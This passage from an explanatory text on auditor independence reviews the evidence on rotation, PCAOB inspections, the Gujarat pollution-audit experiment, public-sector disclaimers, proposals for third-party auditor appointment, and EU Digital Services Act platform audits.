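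At the start of a term, though, rotation does little to reduce the auditor's incentive to please the client, because the auditor still has ten years of fees ahead. An auditor near the end of its term may also hope to sell the company consulting services once its audit work ends. The client still chooses the next auditor, so each mandatory change gives it another chance to look for a lenient one.

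Opponents of rotation worry most that a new auditor may miss errors its predecessor would have recognised. Under DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, rotation could make an auditor less likely to find a problem but more likely to report one it finds. Large companies may also have few firms to choose from, because some of the Big Four may be selling them services that a company's auditor is not allowed to provide.

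### Whether auditors stayed stricter after 2002

After the Act, going-concern warnings became more common among companies in similar trouble, but the increase did not last. A lasting increase would be expected if the Act had made auditors more willing to deliver bad news.

Fargher and Jiang (2008), in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, compared audit reports on financially stressed companies before and after the corporate collapses of 2000 to 2002. Auditors were more likely to give a going-concern warning immediately after the collapses. Slightly fewer companies then failed without a warning, but auditors also warned more companies that survived, as one would expect if they had lowered their threshold without getting better at predicting failure. The extra caution did not clearly continue beyond 2003.

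*Auditor Conservatism after Enron* (Read and Feldmann, 2010) found the same rise and fall in going-concern warnings in the last audit reports of 565 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and 2008. The share of companies that received a warning in the year before bankruptcy rose sharply in 2002 and 2003, then gradually returned to its level before the Enron scandal.

The increase is hard to attribute to the Act. Regular PCAOB inspections began around 2004, just as auditors' caution was fading. Fargher and Jiang, in *Interpreting recent changes in audit modification rates*, found that warnings also increased in Australia, where the Act did not govern local audits. Press attention, fear of lawsuits and the shock of Andersen's collapse could explain an increase in both countries.

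Auditors behaved similarly around the 2008 financial crisis. In a conference paper on 305 companies that went bankrupt between 2008 and 2014, Rickling and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to have given a warning during the crisis and less likely afterwards.

Australia is an exception. Carson, Fargher and Zhang, in *Explaining auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions in Australia*, found that warnings increased for a long time after the crisis, by more than clients' growing risks could explain. They link this to closer scrutiny by regulators, especially the bad publicity that followed the inspections of 2011 and 2012. Inspections continue after a scandal has left the news, which may be why this caution lasted longer.

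These studies provide little evidence about some of the Act's other aims. An auditor stands to earn little from a failing client, so a ban on consulting may affect the auditor's judgment of a healthy company's inventory more than its going-concern warnings.

### Foreign auditors that the PCAOB could not inspect

In the United States, researchers cannot easily separate the effect of inspections from the effects of other changes after Enron, because Congress passed all the main reforms at once and they applied to every auditor of listed companies. Some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in, which made a better test possible.

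Foreign companies that sell securities in the United States must also use auditors registered with the PCAOB. By the end of 2012, the PCAOB had registered 911 foreign audit firms, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*. The Act required it to inspect the firms that audited SEC-registered companies, but China and some European countries kept its inspectors out, citing their own laws and national sovereignty.

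Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also seemed to do less "earnings management", the use of accounting choices to shape reported profits.

The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before PCAOB inspections began. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose these are the shares of financially weak companies that receive a warning:

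| | Before inspections | After inspections began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB can inspect the auditor | 6% | 10% | +4 points |
| PCAOB cannot inspect the auditor | 6% | 7% | +1 point |

The one-point rise where inspectors had no access is an estimate of the increase that would have happened without inspection. Subtracting it from the four-point rise where they had access leaves three points attributable to inspection. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed all four points to inspection.

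This is stronger evidence than the studies of Enron's aftermath for two reasons. First, companies in both groups were subject to American securities law and exposed to the same scandals. *Blind Spots*, the conference version of the study, makes part of this point. Second, governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, so the difference did not arise because weak companies chose lenient auditors or strict auditors volunteered for inspection. Lamoreaux found the effect both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

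The comparison is not a randomised experiment. Governments that admitted the inspectors may have improved their courts or company laws at the same time, and a recession may have hit one group of countries harder. The absence of an earlier gap helps to rule out permanent differences between the countries, but not changes that coincided with inspections.

More going-concern warnings also do not necessarily mean better audits. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia found that inspectors were more likely to find deficiencies in audits that ended with such a warning. Aobdia suggests a "disclaimer effect", in which an auditor may feel protected by the warning and do less thorough work. This is less likely to explain all of the additional warnings in Lamoreaux's study, because warnings, control weaknesses and earnings management all moved in the direction expected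 from stricter audits.

### Other evidence on inspections

How often inspectors visit also seems to matter. Tanyi and Litt (2016), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, compared audit firms above and below 100 listed clients, the line that separates annual inspections from inspections every three years. From 2000 to 2003, the two groups were equally likely to give distressed clients going-concern warnings, and their clients had similar rates of misstatement. After inspections began, the annually inspected firms gave distressed clients more of these warnings than the other firms did. But large and small audit firms differ in other ways, and large firms may have reacted more strongly to Andersen's collapse.

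Inspectors can also push auditors to issue more adverse opinions on internal controls. In 2010, after these opinions had been growing rarer for years, the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine internal control audits more closely. Auditors had a reason to resist, because an adverse opinion makes dismissal more likely. Yet DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse control opinions after inspectors found more deficiencies in their work, including at companies that deserved them.

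Fear of inspectors can also make auditors too cautious. A bank has to estimate how much of its lending it will never recover. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* shows that where inspectors had found more faults in audits of these estimates, listed banks' later estimates became more pessimistic and less accurate. Private banks, whose audits the PCAOB does not inspect, showed no such change. If a bank will lose $20 million, estimates of $10 million and $30 million are equally wrong, but an inspector may be less likely to complain about the higher one.

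Investors seem to value public oversight of auditors on the whole. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements once public oversight of their auditors began. The PCAOB introduced oversight at different times for different auditors and financial years, which helped separate its effect from general market changes. The stronger response suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though not necessarily that the figures had become more accurate.

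### What inspectors find

Audit regulators in many countries still find serious faults in about a third of the audits they inspect. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects results for the six largest international networks of audit firms. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports at least one finding in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies and similar bodies, or 35 percent. The rate fell from 47 percent in 2014 to 26 percent in 2022, then rose again. The networks have agreed to aim for 24 percent by 2027.

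Inspectors found fault with auditors' work on accounting estimates in 22 percent of the audits where they checked it, most often because the auditor had not properly tested the client's assumptions. The rate for going concern was only 5 percent. Several studies suggest that auditors are most likely to give clients the benefit of the doubt on estimates, but estimates are hard to audit even for an auditor who has no wish to please the client.

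According to the survey, regulators also found problems with independence or ethics procedures at 30 percent of the firms where they checked them. The two most common were poor monitoring of the personal independence of partners and staff, and failure to evaluate the other services a firm sold to an audit client. Firms with a written ban on conflicts of interest therefore still had trouble tracking them.

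IFIAR defines a finding as a significant failure to meet auditing standards. A finding does not mean that the accounts were wrong or that the auditor favoured the client. Conversely, an auditor that persuaded itself to accept a doubtful figure may have documented the decision well enough to avoid a finding. Many regulators also pick riskier audits, and their selection changes each year, so the 35 percent figure does not estimate the rate for audits in general.

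### The PCAOB's new board and the Big Four's results

The PCAOB's recent results for the four largest American firms are far better, and people disagree about why. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion:

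| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The PCAOB published the 2025 results in August 2026, after a change of leadership. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, to lead the new board. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget and staff.

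George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved so much so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that such a fall would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. EY's rate dropped from 28 percent to 5 percent in one year. The PCAOB dated its four reports over nine weeks, though it had dated all four on the same day the year before. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the drafts, but he admits that this is speculation because the process is secret.

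The firms have a different explanation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026). In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' association, also sees meaningful progress in the results. Inspectors still reported serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they inspected at two other large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton.

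The longer series weakens Kramer's case a little, because a rate of 8 percent is less surprising next to 12 percent in 2020 than next to 26 percent in 2023. But it also suggests that the rate may partly reflect who runs the PCAOB, though two changes of leadership are too few to establish a pattern. The SEC removed the chair of the 2020 board in 2021 and then appointed a board that promised tougher oversight, and the rate rose. It fell again under the next board, though it had begun to fall before the change.

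Supporters of the new board think oversight had become too burdensome. Atkins called for "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" and a return to the core task of protecting investors, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Appoints New PCAOB Chair and Board Members* (2026). In May the PCAOB set up a council of outside experts to help modernise inspections, partly by basing them more on how well a firm controls its own quality.

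SEC chairs have replaced the PCAOB's board before. Richard Chambers, an adviser at the software company AuditBoard, calls it almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair" in CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026). Auditors can lobby the government, which has the power to dismiss their inspectors.

### Rules still under revision

A new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect in the United States on December 15, 2026. The PCAOB adopted it in 2024 to make firms identify and manage risks to the quality of their audits. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the new board proposed removing parts of it, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. The board adopted amendments in September, and the SEC approved them on November 2.

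Supporters of such changes can argue that firms already face PCAOB inspections, so an outside expert adds cost without adding much protection. But the expert would be most useful in years when inspectors are lenient or short of staff.

The PCAOB's staff are preparing a proposal on its independence rules for the first quarter of 2027, according to the PCAOB's agenda. They are asking whether the PCAOB still needs the ethics and independence standards it took over from the accounting profession in 2003, since these overlap with the SEC's rule. The SEC is also reviewing its own rule. Removing duplicates would save firms effort at little risk if the stricter version survived. But if both bodies relax their rules at once, neither set will make up for gaps in the other.

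Private-equity funds have meanwhile bought stakes in accounting businesses. State laws generally require licensed accountants to control the firm that signs audits, so a fund usually buys the tax and consulting side, which then supplies staff and services to a separate audit firm. In 2024 a group led by New Mountain Capital bought a majority stake in Grant Thornton's American non-audit business in this way.

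The new owners can pay for technology and for the retirement of older partners. But a fund may plan to sell its stake within several years, and investors may not sue over a bad audit until after the sale. Such a fund has less reason than a lifelong partner to worry about the firm's reputation, unless the next buyer checks the quality of past audits and pays less if it is poor.

Ownership also creates new conflicts of interest. Under the SEC's rule, an auditor is not independent if a client has any direct investment in the accounting firm, or if the client's officers or directors own more than 5 percent of the firm's shares. Such ties are harder to track when a fund that owns part of the firm also has stakes in dozens of companies. The PCAOB's staff could address this in the 2027 proposal, because they are also considering how the audit business has changed since 2003.

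## What happens when someone other than the client chooses the auditor

Studies of fees and dismissals compare companies that chose their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took that choice away from some companies, selected at random. The auditors measured pollution instead of checking accounts, but the companies they examined normally hired and paid them, as with financial auditors.

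### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report in a fixed format to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off an auditor for false reports.

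Audit fees were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

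- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the plant paid it nothing.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

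They scored accuracy with this formula:

score for a pollutant = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of re-check readings

The legal limit for one measure of organic waste in water was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose water received no further treatment, re-checks found an average of 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor that reported 28 where the re-check found 191 would score −0.8. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then took the midpoint of the two averages.

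Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also re-checked plants under the old system without telling the auditors that this might happen. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the re-checks exceeded it. The auditors had put 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that keeps a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously good. Only 19 percent of the re-checks fell in that range.

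The estimates for all pollutants together imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Auditors in both groups filled in the same form, so the format can't explain the difference. The honesty of particular firms can't explain it either, because in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them.

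The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Part of this gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants, since it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it used such penalties on about a tenth of the plants, cutting off their water or electricity.

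### Four changes at once

The experiment shows that the changes worked as a package, but not which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If auditors had received higher pay without re-checks, plants could still have bribed them. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fees would not have covered the cost of taking measurements.

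The bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence about its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

The same reform could be less effective for financial auditors than for Gujarat's pollution auditors. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but an estimate of what Northfield Tools' old tools will sell for next year can't be checked that way. A bonus for agreeing with a re-check would be hard to apply to estimates, where auditors seem most likely to give way to clients. Random reassignment would also cost more, because a financial auditor needs much longer than three one-day visits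 to learn a client's business. The reform may also have less to improve, since large accounting firms already face inspections, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Few are likely to skip an audit altogether, as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

### Laboratory tests of hiring and paying

In a laboratory, researchers know each imaginary company's true condition, so they can count how often auditors misreport it. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, created small markets in which either managers or investors could hire and fire the auditor. When investors could do so, auditors compromised their independence in a significantly smaller proportion of cases. The participants' combined gains from trading also seemed to rise, which suggests that honest audits did more than move money from managers to investors.

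That experiment changed who hired the auditor. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* separates hiring from paying. Its authors, Pensamiento and Valdés, had volunteers play suppliers and the auditors who judged whether the suppliers behaved responsibly. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about a supplier, then gave it a good or bad report. The fee was always 60 tokens. These are the shares of good reports in their two studies:

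| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% |
| Supplier only paid | 60% | 64% |
| Supplier did neither | 64% | 62% |

Auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, but not when it only paid them. This difference appeared mostly when the evidence was bad. In the second study, the overall differences were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the auditors' other characteristics. But when the evidence pointed to a bad supplier, auditors gave it a good report 42 percent of the time if it had chosen and paid them, and about 20 percent of the time otherwise.

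Suppliers also favored lenient auditors. In the first study, the supplier who chose first between two auditors could see their past reports. Auditors that had given good reports more than 80 percent of the time were chosen first in 65 percent of cases, compared with 34 to 42 percent for stricter ones.

The lenient auditors did not think better of the suppliers that chose them. Pensamiento and Valdés concluded that the auditors were returning a favour, which fits poorly with the theory that auditors sincerely come to believe what their clients want. The experiments by Moore and colleagues on private judgments support that theory better. In one, 139 auditors from a Big Four firm read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting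 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

The difference is modest, but these auditors had reasons to be on their guard. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". There was also no real client or fee.

In a second experiment, 112 people played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. Advisers then gave a private valuation and earned extra money if it was close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers still averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but they averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

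Some advisers earned a flat fee, while others had a stake in the sale price or hoped for more work from their client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. The gap between the two sides appeared again in a third experiment, in which every adviser earned a flat fee. These results suggest that a fixed fee will not make auditors impartial if they still feel they work for the client.

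The two research teams disagree about how a lenient auditor thinks, but both teams' results support taking the choice of auditor away from the client. Pensamiento and Valdés add that the client could perhaps still pay the auditor. However, their volunteers had no long relationship to protect, and payment by the client may matter more when that client is worth millions of dollars to the auditor over a decade.

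### Local authorities in England

Nearly all English local authorities let Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the Local Government Association, choose their auditor and set the fee, which the authority then pays. These councils cannot switch to a more lenient firm if they dislike an audit report.

These auditors have recently issued hundreds of disclaimers, far more than client pressure or its absence could explain. The immediate cause was a set of government deadlines for clearing a backlog of audits. Auditors had finished only about 1 percent of the audits for 2022–23 by the target date of September 30, 2023. The government then required councils to publish all overdue accounts up to 2022–23 by December 13, 2024, and those for 2023–24 by February 28, 2025. An auditor that had not finished in time generally had to disclaim an opinion.

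Most of these disclaimers therefore show that the auditor ran out of time, not that the council hid anything or got its figures wrong. They also lead to more disclaimers, because the next year's auditor cannot rely on opening balances that nobody has audited, and rebuilding the evidence may take several years.

The audits were late because councils were short of accountants, audit firms were short of staff with public-sector experience, and regulators wanted auditors to do more work on the value of roads and buildings. PSAA's decisions probably contributed. It cut standard fees by 23 percent from 2018–19, and when it signed new contracts five years later it told councils to expect an increase of about 150 percent. An appointing body can protect auditors from their clients and still pay too little for a thorough audit. The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by setting a fee that covered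 the measurements.

Readers learn less from a disclaimer when hundreds of councils receive one together. Residents have to read the auditor's reasons to find out whether the auditor was overworked or their council had lost its records.

### Twenty-nine disclaimers in Washington

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government's accounts, works for Congress, so the departments whose spending it examines cannot dismiss it for a bad report. According to GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026), three problems have prevented it from giving an opinion on the government's main financial statements since the first combined accounts, for fiscal 1997. The Defense Department has serious problems managing its finances, agencies cannot properly match their dealings with one another, and the process for combining their accounts is weak.

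GAO's disclaimer for fiscal 2025 was its 29th in a row. A single disclaimer could cut off a listed company's access to the capital markets, but the Treasury still borrows, and Congress still funds the Defense Department, which received a disclaimer in every full audit from 2018 to 2025. Independence has made GAO willing to report bad news, but its reports have not been enough to make the government fix the problems.

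The audits have still been useful. Parts of the Defense Department reported finding more than $16 billion of property, equipment and inventory that they had not been tracking. GAO estimates that a data system the department built partly to reconcile its accounts has helped it avoid at least $5.5 billion in possible improper payments. These gains came from detailed findings and recommendations, which an agency can act on whatever the auditor's overall opinion is.

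Clean opinions have also become more common, though not steadily. Six of the 24 largest agencies received one for fiscal 1996, more than 20 did in each year from 2011 to 2020, and 15 did for 2025. The Marine Corps became the first military service to earn one, for fiscal 2023. It is hard to know how much of this progress would have happened without audits, because there is no similar unaudited government for comparison.

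Congress has ordered the Defense Department to obtain a clean opinion by the end of 2028. A deadline may encourage effort, but England's experience shows that it can also lead to more disclaimers if nobody provides the staff and records needed to meet it. The plants in Gujarat had a more immediate reason to respond, because they could lose their electricity after a bad report.

### Who could appoint auditors for listed companies

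Reformers have proposed several alternatives to having companies hire their own auditors. *Accounting’s Big Lie*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, considers options ranging from audits by the government to abolishing the audit requirement.

Steven Salterio, a Canadian accounting professor, proposed to the PCAOB in 2011 that a regulator choose the auditor. Smith School of Business' *A Modest Proposal for Auditor Independence* explains that the auditor would set its own fee, the regulator would approve it and the company would pay. Salterio expects companies to keep their books clean to avoid losing control of the cost. Under a 2018 South Korean law, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must generally accept one named by the authorities for the next three.

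The main objection is that a regulator may choose badly. It knows less than the company about which firm understands the business, and it may set the wrong fee, as PSAA seems to have done. It would also share the blame if an auditor it had picked missed a fraud, which could make it less willing to expose the failure. Political pressure is another risk in the United States, where the SEC can replace the PCAOB's board at will.

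A stock exchange could collect a levy from all its listed companies and appoint their auditors. It already sets conditions for listing, and it loses business if investors stop trusting the companies on it. But exchanges earn fees from listed companies and compete for them, so one that appointed strict auditors might lose listings to a rival. The conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the exchange. A rule covering all American exchanges would reduce the problem, though companies could still list abroad.

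In 2002 Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that companies buy insurance against shareholders' losses from false accounts, and that the insurer hire the auditor. Each company would publish its amount of cover and its premium. Suppose Northfield buys $50 million of cover. If the insurer sees a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay the full amount, its expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the auditor finds weak controls and the insurer raises its estimate to 3 percent, the expected cost rises to $1.5 million. The premium would reflect this cost, so investors could use it along with the auditor's opinion to judge the risk.

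Northfield could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay shareholders' claims if the accounts proved false. The possible size of those claims is a bigger problem. Enron's shareholders lost more than an insurer could easily cover, and a financial crisis might expose false accounts at many companies at once. An insurer also wants to avoid paying, so it might exclude the worst frauds or fight claims for years.

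In *Strengthening Auditor Independence*, O'Connor (2006) proposes ending the compulsory annual audit and giving shareholders the right to commission audits that they alone would control, at the company's expense. Accounts for new share offerings would still need an audit. O'Connor points to the British law of 1929, under which shareholders elected the auditor, and argues that Congress borrowed parts of that law without adopting the system around them.

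Mayhew and Pike's results support letting investors choose the auditor, but a real company may have a million shareholders, most of whom own too little to spend time comparing auditors. They might approve whichever firm the managers recommend. Shareholders who plan to sell soon also have a conflict of interest, because flattering accounts would benefit them at the expense of whoever buys their shares.

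## Graded opinions in audits of online platforms and security controls

Companies also hire auditors to check things other than accounts, such as carbon emissions, data security or compliance with a law. The auditors use much the same scale of opinions for this work. They rarely give a negative opinion on accounts, but they nearly always give one in the European Union's audits of large online platforms.

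### A standard for auditing almost anything

The IAASB's general standard for this work is ISAE 3000. An auditor who finds a problem asks the same questions as in a financial audit and, depending on the answers, issues a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer.

A financial auditor can compare accounts with the accounting rules. For other subjects, the auditor first needs "suitable criteria", which under ISAE 3000 must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would get similar results from applying them. "Northfield Tools keeps customers' data safe" is too vague to be reliable. "Northfield cancels a departing employee's password within 24 hours" is precise but incomplete as a test of security, because Northfield could do this and still leave customer files on a public website.

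Criteria may come from a law or a professional body, or the company may write its own. In that case, the company could give itself 30 days to cancel passwords and pass easily, so the auditor has to judge whether the criteria are suitable as well as whether the company meets them. An auditor who discovers partway through that the criteria are unsuitable but continues the work must give a modified conclusion.

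### Security reports that only customers see

A business that stores its payroll data with a software company wants to know that the data is safe but can't inspect the company's systems. The software company therefore often pays an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, a type of report designed by the AICPA. The auditor checks the software company's controls against the AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, up to four other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

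Suppose the auditor of a Type 2 report picks 25 employees who left the software company and finds that two kept their passwords for a week after leaving. The auditor lists this as an exception. If another control would have stopped the two from logging in, the auditor may still give an unqualified opinion. If no other control would have stopped them, and the company therefore did not meet one of the criteria, the auditor qualifies the opinion. Unlike readers of a financial audit report, customers can read the list of exceptions and decide for themselves.

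The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to customers and others who know enough about the system to understand them, and companies usually ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement. No public register collects the opinions, so nobody can reliably count how many are qualified. Reports gathered from customers would give a biased count, because a company with a bad report may avoid showing it to anyone.

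### Yearly audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires public audit reports. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must remove illegal content when someone properly reports it, explain their decisions to users, keep a public archive of advertisements, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so its first audit should be complete by about the end of 2027.

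Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to pay for an audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers the audits one of the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders previously had no way to verify what platforms reported about themselves. The platform chooses the auditor, but it must not tie the fee to the result or hire an auditor that sold it related consulting in the past year. A platform that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons.

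The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the scale. For each duty, the auditor concludes one of the following:

- "positive" if the platform complied
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks
- "negative" if it did not comply

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, however many duties the platform fulfilled. If no conclusion is negative, a single "positive with comments" makes the overall opinion "positive with comments".

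This rule does not allow an overall "except for" opinion. If a platform has 50 duties, each with an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 percent. Some auditors have reintroduced the "except for" grade. The legend in the 2025 audit report on Google Play, published by Google (2025), separates "partial compliance (negative – except for)" from "not in compliance".

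### The results so far

Platforms published the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 as negative, all except Wikipedia's. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts negative overall opinions for 16 platforms, or 84 percent. The counts may differ because some reports contained negative conclusions but no overall opinion. KPMG is one of the auditors, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

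In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. These are the results for 12 platforms whose auditors are easy to identify:

| Auditor | Platform | Any negative conclusion in 2024 | Overall opinion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram | Yes | None given |
| EY | Snapchat | Yes | Positive with comments |
| EY | YouTube, Google Search, Pinterest | Yes | Negative |
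| KPMG | TikTok | Yes | Negative |
| KPMG, then another firm | AliExpress | Yes | Negative |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com | Yes | Negative |
| FTI Consulting, then BDO | X | Yes | Negative |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | No | Negative |

Ten of the other 11 platforms in the second round received negative opinions, and the pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive one.

The picture is much milder duty by duty. Among the conclusions that auditors reached, the negative share fell from 11 percent in the first round to 6 percent in the second, while the positive share rose from 72 to 79 percent. Negative conclusions were concentrated in a few areas, as KPMG's figures for 2025 show:

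| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Tell users the outcome of their complaints | 57% | 19% | 24% | 0% |
| Publish full figures on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
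| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Offer a feed not based on profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors were most willing to criticise failures they could establish from records, such as a late or missing notice. They mostly preferred to make comments on the broad duties about risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found the first round's comments generally vague and procedural. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and at least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed an assessment.

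### Declining to judge what the Commission is investigating

Auditors often reached no conclusion on the duties that most interested the Commission. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both platforms were under investigation. EY argued that the Commission might have significant contrary evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

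Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for these gaps. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors are right that a regulator may know more than they do, but that is true of many audits. An auditor needs only a high level of confidence based on the evidence it can get, and financial auditors regularly give opinions on companies that the SEC is investigating.

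FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on risk duties even though the Commission was already investigating them. One reason for the conclusions was that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation.

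This looks like opinion shopping, although Albert is inferring X's motive. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any duty in 2025, but BDO gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. Under the Commission's rule, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative, so BDO's opinion appears inconsistent with it. Readers who see only the word "negative" could also think BDO found a breach.

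Unlike X, 16 of the 18 platforms with at least one negative conclusion in the first round kept their auditor. This suggests that a platform can tolerate a negative opinion, though perhaps only when the criticism concerns late notices rather than the design of its service.

### Whose benchmarks

The Act requires platforms to act "without undue delay" and to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, but it does not define these terms. Under the Commission's regulation, auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. For one of its duties, Facebook interpreted "without undue delay" as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, for which the penalty was a 24-hour block.

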